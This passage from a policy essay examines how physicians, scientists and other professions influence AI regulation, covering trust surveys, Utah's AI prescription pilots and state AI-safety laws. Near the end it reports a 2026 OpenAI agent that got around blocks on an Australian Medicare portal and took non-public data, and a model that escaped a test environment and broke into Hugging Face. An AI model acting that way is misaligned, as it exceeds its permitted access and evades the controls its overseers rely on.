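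These results are compatible, because the climate scientist supported a policy in his own field while *Nature* took a side in an election. A Republican can disagree with a scientist about coal plants without seeing him as a political opponent, but will find it harder to see a journal that endorses the other party's candidate as neutral. In an experiment with invented academic profiles, Alabrese and colleagues (2024) also found that people considered scientists less credible the more strongly their posts leaned left or right.

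An association can therefore probably ask for a specific policy without losing much credibility, but endorsing a candidate is riskier. The evidence on policy requests is limited, though, because one Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, and people might react differently to a scientist who campaigns for years. Some policy requests do reduce credibility, as recommending nuclear plants did, and the experiment doesn't show why that one did.

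A messenger's politics can also help persuade people. Porter Magee summarizes an experiment in which Adam Berinsky gave about 1,600 people corrections of a false rumour that President Obama's health care law would create "death panels".

| What participants read | Support for the law |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the rumour | 51% |
| The rumour | 42% |
| The rumour and a nonpartisan correction | 46% |
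| The rumour and a Republican's correction | 48% |
| The rumour and a Democrat's correction | 37% |

The Republican was defending a law that his own party opposed, so people had less reason to suspect his motives. With groups of about 320, the 11-point gap between the Republican and the Democrat is probably not due to chance, but the gap between the Republican and the nonpartisan source could easily be. This is some of the best evidence that disinterested sources are more persuasive to the public, although it does not show that disinterested professions get more laws passed.

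### Whom people say they trust

Physicians start with an advantage over most people who try to influence policy. In Gallup's December 2024 poll, 76% of Americans rated nurses' honesty and ethics as high or very high, and 53% said the same of medical doctors, compared with 8% for members of Congress and 4% for lobbyists. Engineers scored 60% in the 2023 poll. Doctors' rating fell from 77% in 2020 to 53% in 2024, so a profession can lose much of its advantage within a few years. The polling company Ipsos found a similar order in 32 countries in 2024, when 58% of people considered doctors trustworthy, 56% scientists, and about 15% politicians.

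Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people for *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. People were more confident in scientists' competence than in their honesty or good intentions, and 42% thought scientists paid attention to other people's views. About half wanted scientists to be more involved in making policy. Scientists thus face no general crisis of trust, but a large minority doubts that they listen.

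The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. According to ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts*, people viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. But opinions of AI scientists were less politicized, according to the title of the research paper quoted in *AI perceived more negatively than climate science or science in general* (2025).

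This might not hurt AI researchers who warn about their own field. Someone who already thinks AI research is dangerous has a reason to believe a researcher who agrees, especially one with something to lose by admitting it. But the same person might be less willing to let AI researchers write the rules. The Annenberg surveys tested neither possibility.

### Who delivers a warning about AI

There seems to be no published experiment that changes only who gives a warning about catastrophic AI risk. The nearest one concerns AI's effect on the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read good news, bad news or nothing about this effect. The news came from either a scientist or a journalist.

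Participants rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. Bad news lowered the rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. Good news from either raised it by about 20 points. The messenger affected only one of the measured outcomes, people's interest in buying a fridge with AI.

However, the journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so both groups heard indirectly from scientists. A comparison with a company spokesman or a politician might have produced a larger difference. People may also need expert judgement less for electricity use, which is easy to understand, than for the claim that future AI systems could escape human control.

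*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment on AI experts. Each read either a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy or the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention catastrophe. The three warnings made different arguments in different styles, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the author from the effect of the text. It had 111 participants, or fewer than 30 for each reading, which is enough to detect only a large effect.

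Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) offers a more recent hint from focus groups in which American liberals and conservatives heard arguments for AI safety rules in July and August 2026. The July script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

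For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident persuaded people much more than the executives had. The comparison was not randomized, and Engagious had also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result fits the history of boilers, where legislators ignored engineers' reports but acted after explosions. It is weak evidence about how persuasive scientists are, since the executives had a commercial interest in AI.

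A long discussion can also change minds, at least among people who choose to attend. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who went to a talk and debate at Harvard about a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. There was no control group, and people who were already worried were more likely to come, so the change is weak evidence of how the wider public would respond.

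### Why changing opinions may not change a law

People can accept a warning without wanting a new law. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, bad news moved people's view of AI's environmental impact by 29 points but raised support for stricter regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points on a scale of the same length. Many participants already supported regulation.

The Engagious groups showed almost the reverse. People supported six proposed rules, such as government testing and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. Convincing such people that AI might cause a catastrophe might therefore add little support for rules they already favoured.

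People also have to care enough about a policy they support to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that AI experts' public warnings have attracted wide media coverage, but that there is little strong evidence they increased the public's interest in regulation. The Levine and Kline experiments suggest one possible reason: a threat can discourage people from acting even when they believe it is real.

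Politicians may then ignore or misread public opinion. Bergan describes an experiment in which state and local policymakers rated imaginary constituents who disagreed with them as less knowledgeable. In a later experiment by Bergan and two colleagues, local officials were more likely to think a letter writer understood the issue if the letter cited a study. An association can use this finding by giving its members studies to cite, but the researchers did not measure whether any official changed position. Research on whether policy follows public opinion is also mixed, according to a 2021 review cited in *Writing Your Representatives*.

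Even a campaign that has a large effect on legislators may not win a majority. Suppose a bill has 45 of the 51 votes it needs in a chamber of 100. A campaign contacts 20 legislators and raises their support by 20 percentage points, as in New Hampshire. That adds four votes, and the bill fails with 49. Contacting all 100 would add 20 votes if the effect stayed the same, enough to pass the bill. But a campaign that large would give opponents a reason to contact the same legislators, and none of these experiments measured how legislators vote when both sides contact them.

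## Professional associations and AI in licensed work

An AI system that offers therapy or renews a prescription does work that state law usually reserves for licensed people. Professional associations have a much stronger claim to jurisdiction here than physicians had over nuclear strategy, and they are often defending existing law. They have helped win new laws in Illinois and California. But Utah let AI renew prescriptions and continued to do so after its own medical licensing board objected.

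### Therapy in Illinois and titles in California

In August 2025 Illinois enacted the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which Representative Bob Morgan sponsored. Only licensed professionals may now offer therapy in the state. They may use AI for scheduling and notes, but AI may not make treatment decisions on its own or talk with clients as a therapist would. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

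The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for the bill. Psychologists' role is less clear. Their national association had urged the Federal Trade Commission to investigate chatbots that posed as therapists. This helped put the subject in the news, but it is weak evidence that psychologists shaped the Illinois law. Parents had also sued a chatbot company over a teenager's suicide, so legislators had reason to act even without hearing from either profession.

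California's AB 489, which the governor signed that October, is narrower. Assemblymember Mia Bonta introduced the bill, and the California Medical Association and SEIU California, a union with many members in health care, formally sponsored it, as outside organizations can do in California. The law forbids AI companies to use titles or phrases, in advertising or in a chatbot's replies, that imply a licensed person is providing the care. A chatbot may still give the same medical advice if it is not presented as a clinician. Formal sponsorship is fairly good evidence that the medical association influenced the law's content.

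Both laws extended a familiar rule, that people without a licence may not pass themselves off as professionals, and neither threatened a large industry. The Illinois law led at least one company, the maker of a therapy app called Ash, to stop offering its app there. But the law does not appear to cover general chatbots that are not marketed as therapy. People who lose access to a therapy app may turn to one of those, so it is hard to say whether the law has reduced harm.

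### How Utah set its licensing rules aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 through SB 149. The office can temporarily waive regulations for a company that wants to test AI, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The company submits a deployment and safety plan, the office consults specialists, and the state signs an agreement listing the rules it will not enforce. The legislature does not vote on each agreement. Earlier agreements covered a mental health app for teenagers and an AI tool for diagnosing dental conditions (JD Supra, *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process*).

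In October 2025 Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI would renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the text. The division promised not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice, and not to discipline clinicians merely for being the named prescriber on renewals for patients they had never dealt with. Patients kept their right to sue the company. The agreement ran for 12 months, with one extension possible, and the office could end it at any time.

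The AI may renew prescriptions for up to 90 days for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. In the first phase a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was running. The board is a state body, not a professional association, but the members who signed its letter of April 20, 2026 were eight physicians and three physician assistants. They argued that every refill requires someone to check for side effects and new drug interactions and to assess whether the medicine still works. They asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

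Officials refused the next day, saying that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was only advisory. They also complained that the board had bypassed the open meetings law by writing outside a public meeting. But they offered to share the pilot's data and later set up a joint working group with the board.

The American College of Physicians (2026), a professional association for internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board in June to support a cautious approach. In July the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and ten other organizations asked the national federation of medical boards to have its members oppose such systems. Utah instead expanded the programme in October, adding pilots for acne prescriptions, refills and pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

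Nolla Health's acne service goes further than Doctronic's because its AI issues first prescriptions, though only from a short list of skin treatments. According to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, a physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

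SB 149 deprived Utah's physicians of the usual advantage of defending existing policy. Once the office had signed the agreement, the board had no veto and had to persuade the state to act. The physicians could not stop the pilot by withholding cooperation either, because Doctronic had its own doctors to review the renewals.

A licence gives physicians jurisdiction only as long as the state enforces it. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, described the issue much as Abbott might have. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, he says practitioners regard the lines of who does what in medicine as "kind of sacred" and calls his department "the entity that draws and redraws those lines all the time".

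### What the renewal pilot has found

In the pilot's first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and that at least one of two reviewers agreed with 97%. So out of every 100 requests, the AI would have renewed about two that neither physician approved (3% of 72). The AI also referred some cases to physicians on clinical grounds, and they thought it had been too cautious in 31% of them.

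These results are encouraging but limited, because the sample was small and the reviewers worked with Doctronic. The state has started an independent review. The American College of Physicians points out that agreement with physicians does not establish that the system is safe, since the system and the reviewer might both miss the same important thing. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

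A short trial can easily miss rare harms. If 300 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 1,000 serious harms in 100,000 renewals.

Deliberate misuse is another concern. Security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). Utah's prescription-renewal pilot has some separate safeguards. The legal scholar Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, considers the pilot's safeguards meaningful.

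The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so physicians still made the decision they most wanted to keep. Officials told the board that in the next phase clinicians would review prescriptions soon after the AI issued them, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10% of cases. Checking only 10% would be much closer to the autonomous renewals that the American College of Physicians opposes.

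### What the AMA asked for in 2026

The American Medical Association (AMA) responded to AI with a series of policies and frameworks. In June, its delegates opposed letting insurers use AI instead of a physician's review to decide whether to pay for care. The AMA also announced in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* that it would press for regular audits of these tools and for insurers to disclose the reasoning behind refusals.

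The American Medical Association (AMA) took longer to act on licensing. In March, Roxanne Tyroch, a physician, submitted a resolution to its section for private practice. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) called for the AMA to draft model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing, and against giving AI "providers" their own licences. In November, the AMA announced a new policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician.

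In August, the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework listing five enduring responsibilities of physicians, including clinical judgement and human connection. In October, the AMA published another on AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision. Under that framework, agents must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026) in Becker's Hospital Review.

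On October 1 the AMA also joined the American College of Physicians and the organizations representing family physicians, pediatricians, surgeons, and obstetricians and gynecologists in a statement on the role of AI in health care (American College of Physicians, *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence*, 2026). Utah's approval of the acne pilot became public four days later.

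| AMA position | Binding rules by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physicians should review insurers' AI-assisted refusals | Apparently no federal law, but California has had a similar law since January 2025 |
| AI cannot hold a physician's licence | States already license only people; apparently no new law based on the policy |
| Physicians have five enduring responsibilities | None; the framework describes a role |
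| AI agents must earn clinical authority through evidence | Apparently none |
| Joint statement of six physician organizations | Apparently none |
| Clearer liability for harm from clinical AI | Apparently none based on the proposal |
| Federal oversight of generative AI according to its risk | The Food and Drug Administration issued a discussion paper in August, but apparently no rule |

The California law on insurers came before the AMA's June policy, so the policy cannot have caused it. The California Medical Association sponsored the law. State medical associations have a better record on AI than the AMA so far, perhaps because states regulate medical practice and Congress passes few laws on any subject.

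The American Medical Association (AMA) has called for clear accountability when clinical AI harms a patient. Its existing policy, reprinted in Tyroch's resolution, says that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance, and that physicians who had no reason to suspect a problem should not be liable. The AMA has also asked the Food and Drug Administration to match its oversight of generative AI to the risk. In August, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) found that questions of liability and payment remained largely unaddressed.

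The American Medical Association (AMA) may have had its clearest influence on a binding AI rule earlier, when it objected to a 2022 federal proposal to make physicians liable for discrimination by clinical algorithms. The final rule of 2024 required physicians only to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such discrimination. The AMA's *For health AI to work, physicians and patients have to trust it* called this version significantly more permissive, though still concerning. The AMA's objection probably helped narrow the rule, but many others also commented.

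Some physicians disagree with the AMA. Owens describes an August article in *JAMA*, the AMA's own journal, in which the physician and former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his coauthors argued that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks, including diagnosis and prescribing. They also argued that keeping a human involved may make care worse. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, replied that performing a diagnostic test is not the whole practice of medicine. That may be true, but it does not show that a physician should approve every renewal.

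These proposals concern the care of individual patients. A separate campaign group, Physicians for AI Safety, has taken up catastrophic risk.

### Lawyers, nurses and teachers

Lawyers have had more power than doctors to stop AI from doing their work. In many states the bar or the courts enforce the rules against unlicensed practice of law, while Utah's medical board could only advise the people who enforced the rules for medicine. In early 2023 the company DoNotPay planned to have its AI tell a defendant what to say in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan after state bar officials warned that he could face prosecution.

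Lawyers' influence over technology policy depends partly on who makes the rules. In 2020 Utah's Supreme Court, which regulates lawyers in the state, began letting companies owned by non-lawyers test new legal services, including some that used software. California's State Bar considered a similar programme, but the legislature blocked it in 2022 after lawyers' groups objected.

Nurses won protection for their titles in a 2025 Oregon law, supported by the Oregon Nurses Association, that bars AI from using the title "nurse." Like AB 489, it restricts the titles a system may use and leaves most of the work open to AI. That makes such laws easier to pass, but employers can still use AI for tasks that nurses used to do.

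Teachers' groups have supported restrictions on AI and also worked with AI companies. A community college faculty association backed a 2024 California law that requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a qualified person. In 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), a union, accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic for an academy to train teachers in AI. The money may help teachers, but the AMA's experience with tobacco companies is a reason to watch whether it affects the union's demands. So far it has not stopped the union from criticizing AI in medicine. The AFT also represents health workers, and it signed Public Citizen's July letter.

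### Protecting patients or protecting income

Physicians who oppose AI prescribing may be protecting patients, their own income, or both. They have an obvious financial interest, since some AI services charge far less than a doctor's visit usually costs. Doctronic charges $4 for a prescription renewal, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and Nolla's acne service starts at $4.99 a month.

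But renewals are weak evidence for the income explanation. Clinicians often renew prescriptions without seeing the patient, and many are not paid separately for it. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a 2024 AMA article suggesting that physicians could save two hours a day by writing prescriptions that last a year. Physicians who wanted only to protect their income might be glad to give up this work, although some renewals lead to paid visits. The article also weakens the licensing board's safety argument, because a physician who writes a year's prescription does not reassess the patient at every refill.

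Public Citizen's support for the board gives some weight to the safety explanation, since the group has no medical income to protect. Its reasons include the lack of independent evidence that these systems are safe and the risk that supervising physicians will approve whatever the AI recommends. But its support shows only that a group without a financial stake can find the safety argument convincing, not why the physicians made it.

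One of the AMA's existing policies fits a defence of jurisdiction better than a concern for safety. The AMA generally wants a "qualified human" to be able to override AI in medical decisions, and it defines that person as a licensed physician. In Utah, nurse practitioners and some other clinicians can also prescribe. To justify its definition on safety alone, the AMA would need evidence that these clinicians supervise AI less well than physicians do.

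The two Utah pilots offer a better test because the explanations predict different reactions to them. Renewing drugs for diabetes or depression is riskier for patients than prescribing a cream for acne, but the acne service is more likely to replace a paid visit. If safety matters most to physicians, they should object more to the renewals, whereas if income matters most, they should object more to the acne service, and dermatologists should object most. The comparison is imperfect because physicians might also oppose the acne pilot for fear that AI will soon prescribe more dangerous drugs. Researchers could also ask whether salaried physicians, who lose less when a patient skips a visit, accept the same AI system more readily than those paid per visit.

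The strongest evidence about physicians' motives would come from how they respond to good results. The American College of Physicians has said that before AI renews prescriptions autonomously, it wants, among other things, independent, peer-reviewed evidence of safety and effectiveness in varied groups of patients. If a large independent trial met the College's standards and it dropped its objection, that would be hard to explain by income alone. If it kept demanding new evidence, self-interest would become the better explanation. Tyroch's proposed ban on AI prescribing has no exception for good evidence, so it would apply even if the results were excellent.

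## Coalitions that warn of catastrophic risk from AI

Since 2023, AI researchers, company executives, unions, religious groups and some physicians have signed public warnings that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. California and New York later passed laws on the most powerful AI models. These laws mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report accidents, whereas several warnings called for a halt to development.

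### The statements

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, incorporated a new AI company the same month.

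Physicians joined in that May, when Frederik Federspiel, Ruth Mitchell and three colleagues, some of them from IPPNW, published *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence* in *BMJ Global Health*. According to Axios' *Docs warn about AI's "existential threat to humanity"* (2023), they warned of surveillance and propaganda that could weaken democracy, weapons that could kill "at an industrial scale" without human supervision, and unemployment, which often harms health. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI may pose ‘existential threat,’ physicians warn in BMJ* reports that they also asked for a moratorium on "self-improving artificial general intelligence". No government adopted a moratorium on such AI, which would be able to learn the full range of human tasks and improve itself.

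Three weeks later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) named as signatories the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. According to the center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the aim was to open up discussion. The statement called for no particular policy, so people who disagreed about policy could sign it.

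In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely. The institute has listed more than 70,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. But the statement does not define scientific agreement or public support, so an official could not tell from it when to lift the ban.

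*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, published in March 2026, includes a similar prohibition among its 33 demands. It also calls for off-switches, safety tests for chatbots, legal liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. Unions, evangelical groups and Public Citizen also endorsed it, but so did many small businesses, so the number of endorsing organizations is a poor measure of the coalition's strength.

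Polls published with these statements found wide support. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in 2025, 64% of respondents agreed with the proposed prohibition and 5% preferred the status quo. In the Declaration's poll of 1,004 likely voters, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. The organizers chose the questions, and neither figure measures how many people would base their vote on this issue.

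### Physicians for AI Safety

A British general practitioner, a psychiatrist in Pittsburgh and a German physician working in Switzerland founded the campaign group Physicians for AI Safety in September 2026. Its one-sentence statement calls preventing "severe harm from AI" a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, it does not mention extinction, so a doctor can sign it without believing that AI might kill everyone.

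In *Physicians for AI Safety* (2026), Armitage, Khurana and Jentzen oppose deploying advanced AI systems without proven safeguards. They support independent testing, openness about safety incidents and effective governance. But they kept their statement short so that doctors could sign it without endorsing any forecast or policy. Their article does not give the number of signatories. A recruiting letter mentions Ira Helfand, a former president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, but this is weak evidence of how many doctors agree.

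Deaton (2026), in *Physicians For AI Safety*, a blog post that reproduces the letter, attributes the sentence to the new group and "six prominent physician organizations". This appears to be a mistake, and the AMA does not appear to have endorsed the warning about severe harm. The AMA and five other associations did issue a joint statement at about that time, but it concerns AI in patient care, judging by the passages quoted by Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*. They issued the statement a day after the US health secretary said AI could give a better-informed second opinion than any doctor in the country.

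Armitage (2025), in *Artificial general intelligence*, argues that doctors have "substantial credibility" to warn about this technology because it threatens public health. They do have credibility about the consequences, such as what would happen to patients if an attack disabled hospital records. But the main dispute is over whether AI systems will escape human control, and medical training is little help in answering that.

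IPPNW instead concludes that governments must eliminate nuclear weapons. In its *Vital Signs* (2026), Ruth Mitchell argues that this is necessary because nobody can reverse the integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) describes a meeting at the Vatican in July where Nobel laureates, scientists and religious leaders urged governments to halt both arms races. Governments could take a smaller step by keeping people in charge of any decision to launch. The American and Chinese presidents affirmed that principle in November 2024, although their statement was not a treaty.

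### What the computing associations have endorsed

ACM, IEEE and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main association for AI researchers, do not appear to have endorsed any of these statements. ACM's technology policy committees published principles for generative AI in June 2023, which cover limits on deployment and ways to correct errors. IEEE has mostly written standards, including one from 2021 on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standards could become binding if governments adopted them, as states adopted the boiler code, but they do not limit how powerful a system may be.

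AAAI's leaders came closest to answering the pause letter. In April 2023, 19 current and former leaders of the association acknowledged serious risks in a published letter but called for more research and cooperation, not a pause. Two years later, an AAAI panel on the future of AI research published a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers. About 70% opposed halting research on artificial general intelligence until there was a way to control it fully. An association whose members hold these views would have trouble endorsing a prohibition, though opinion may have changed since the AI incidents of 2026.

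Some prominent members have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* as individuals, including Stuart Russell and Moshe Vardi, a former editor of ACM's main magazine. The American Federation of Teachers signed it as an organization, even though it had accepted money from AI companies for its training academy.

### Scarce workers and what they could refuse

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) tries to explain why people who worked on AI won several disputes between 2013 and 2019. In April 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense. Google announced in June that it would not renew the contract. That spring, 50 researchers also began boycotting KAIST, a South Korean university, over a suspected autonomous weapons project, and the university soon promised not to work on such weapons.

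Belfield gives two main reasons for these successes. AI researchers attended the same conferences and shared norms of responsibility, which made it easier to act together. They were also hard to replace. Estimates of the global talent pool ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, and specialists with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

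Belfield also applied Cross's work on when experts persuade. He found that AI researchers had good access to officials, had entered the debate early and were more cohesive than their opponents. But he expected their influence to shrink as the issue became more political, and he doubted that a larger workforce would stay as cohesive.

Most of the successes were company decisions rather than changes in binding policy, and they could be temporary. The Department of Defense continued Maven with other contractors, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Belfield's best example of influence on a law comes from the European Union, where an official expert group wrote ethics guidelines for AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 cites those guidelines, which is good evidence that they affected its content. But the European Commission had chosen the group's 52 members, some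 of whom came from industry.

Workers with scarce skills can also use their leverage against oversight. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code, which has probably weakened this leverage. Suppose AI does 80% of a laboratory's engineering without human help and people do the rest. If three in ten engineers refuse to work, output falls by 6% instead of 30%. But if people have to check all the AI's work before it can be used, the same refusal could still slow everything by about 30%. Engineers' leverage therefore depends less on how much code AI writes than on whether the work can continue without them. The few researchers who decide what to build may still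 be hard to replace, but a small group is less likely to refuse together than thousands of employees were in 2018.

Employees also have information that outsiders lack. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation. In February 2026, a senior safeguards researcher at Anthropic resigned, warning that the "world is in peril", according to Healthbeat (2026). A company loses little labour when one employee resigns, but an insider can reveal a specific danger that regulators would otherwise miss.

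### From a veto to two state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The Center for AI Safety's political arm formally sponsored it, which is fairly good evidence that the coalition influenced the text. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. A year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill by Wiener. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

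| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Companies write one, follow it and hire outside auditors | Large developers publish one and follow it | Large developers publish one and follow it |
| Models that could cause mass harm | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No such ban | No such ban; Hochul had it removed |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut a model down | Not required | Not required |
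| Reporting serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and more for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 |

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other members of Congress. Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies asked Newsom to sign it. Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size, whether or not people used them in risky settings. The companies' opposition probably mattered too, but we can't tell how much from the reason he gave.

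After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend an alternative. The group's leaders included the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, a prominent critic of SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency about safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener revised SB 53 to match. Anthropic endorsed the new bill. Most large developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so the law required little change from them.

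Campaign groups deserve some credit for SB 53. Encode, a group founded by young people, helped sponsor both SB 53 and the failed bill that preceded it, which gave Newsom a reason to seek an alternative. But the experts he appointed had more influence over SB 53's final content, and company opposition helps explain why it lacked outside audits and a ban on dangerous releases. Its whistleblower protections resemble what the employees had requested in 2024, though the experts recommended them too.

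In New York, Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the original RAISE Act, and campaign groups supported it. Governor Kathy Hochul then cut its penalties and modeled the final version on California's law. As with boilers, one state's rules made a similar law easier to adopt elsewhere, because companies preferred uniform requirements.

### Congress and the states

The coalition's clearest federal success came in July 2025, when the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. AI safety groups opposed the ban, but so did governors, state attorneys general and child safety groups. A compromise between two Republican senators had also just collapsed, so the vote overstates how many senators had firmly opposed the ban from the start. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state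 AI laws in court, which put SB 53 at risk even without the ban.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would prohibit superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since made a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress. Both proposals resemble demands in the Declaration, which is necessary but not sufficient to show that the coalition influenced them. Sanders had his own reasons to oppose the companies, including concerns about jobs and the concentration of wealth, and neither proposal had become law by December.

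### The incidents of 2026

Two incidents made loss of control easier for politicians to understand. One was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. The other happened in June but did not become public until September. An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending in Australia repeatedly hit blocks on a government Medicare portal, got around them, took non-public information and wrote files to the server.

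Armitage and colleagues report that OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach in August and told the Australian agency on September 10 by emailing a public inbox. The prime minister announced the breach two weeks later. Officials do not believe the agent obtained personal information, and nobody was hurt. The boiler explosions that moved legislators killed dozens of people, so these incidents may produce less lasting pressure.

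SB 53 probably would not have required a report of the Medicare breach. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury, and covers deception by a model only in narrow circumstances. A model that breaks into a health server without hurting anyone could fall outside both. Legislators who want warnings before a disaster would need a broader definition of a reportable incident.

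On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). The incident explains the lawsuit better than any open letter does. The case may show how far existing law covers such harms, but it was only weeks old in early December.

Governments also discussed international rules that autumn:

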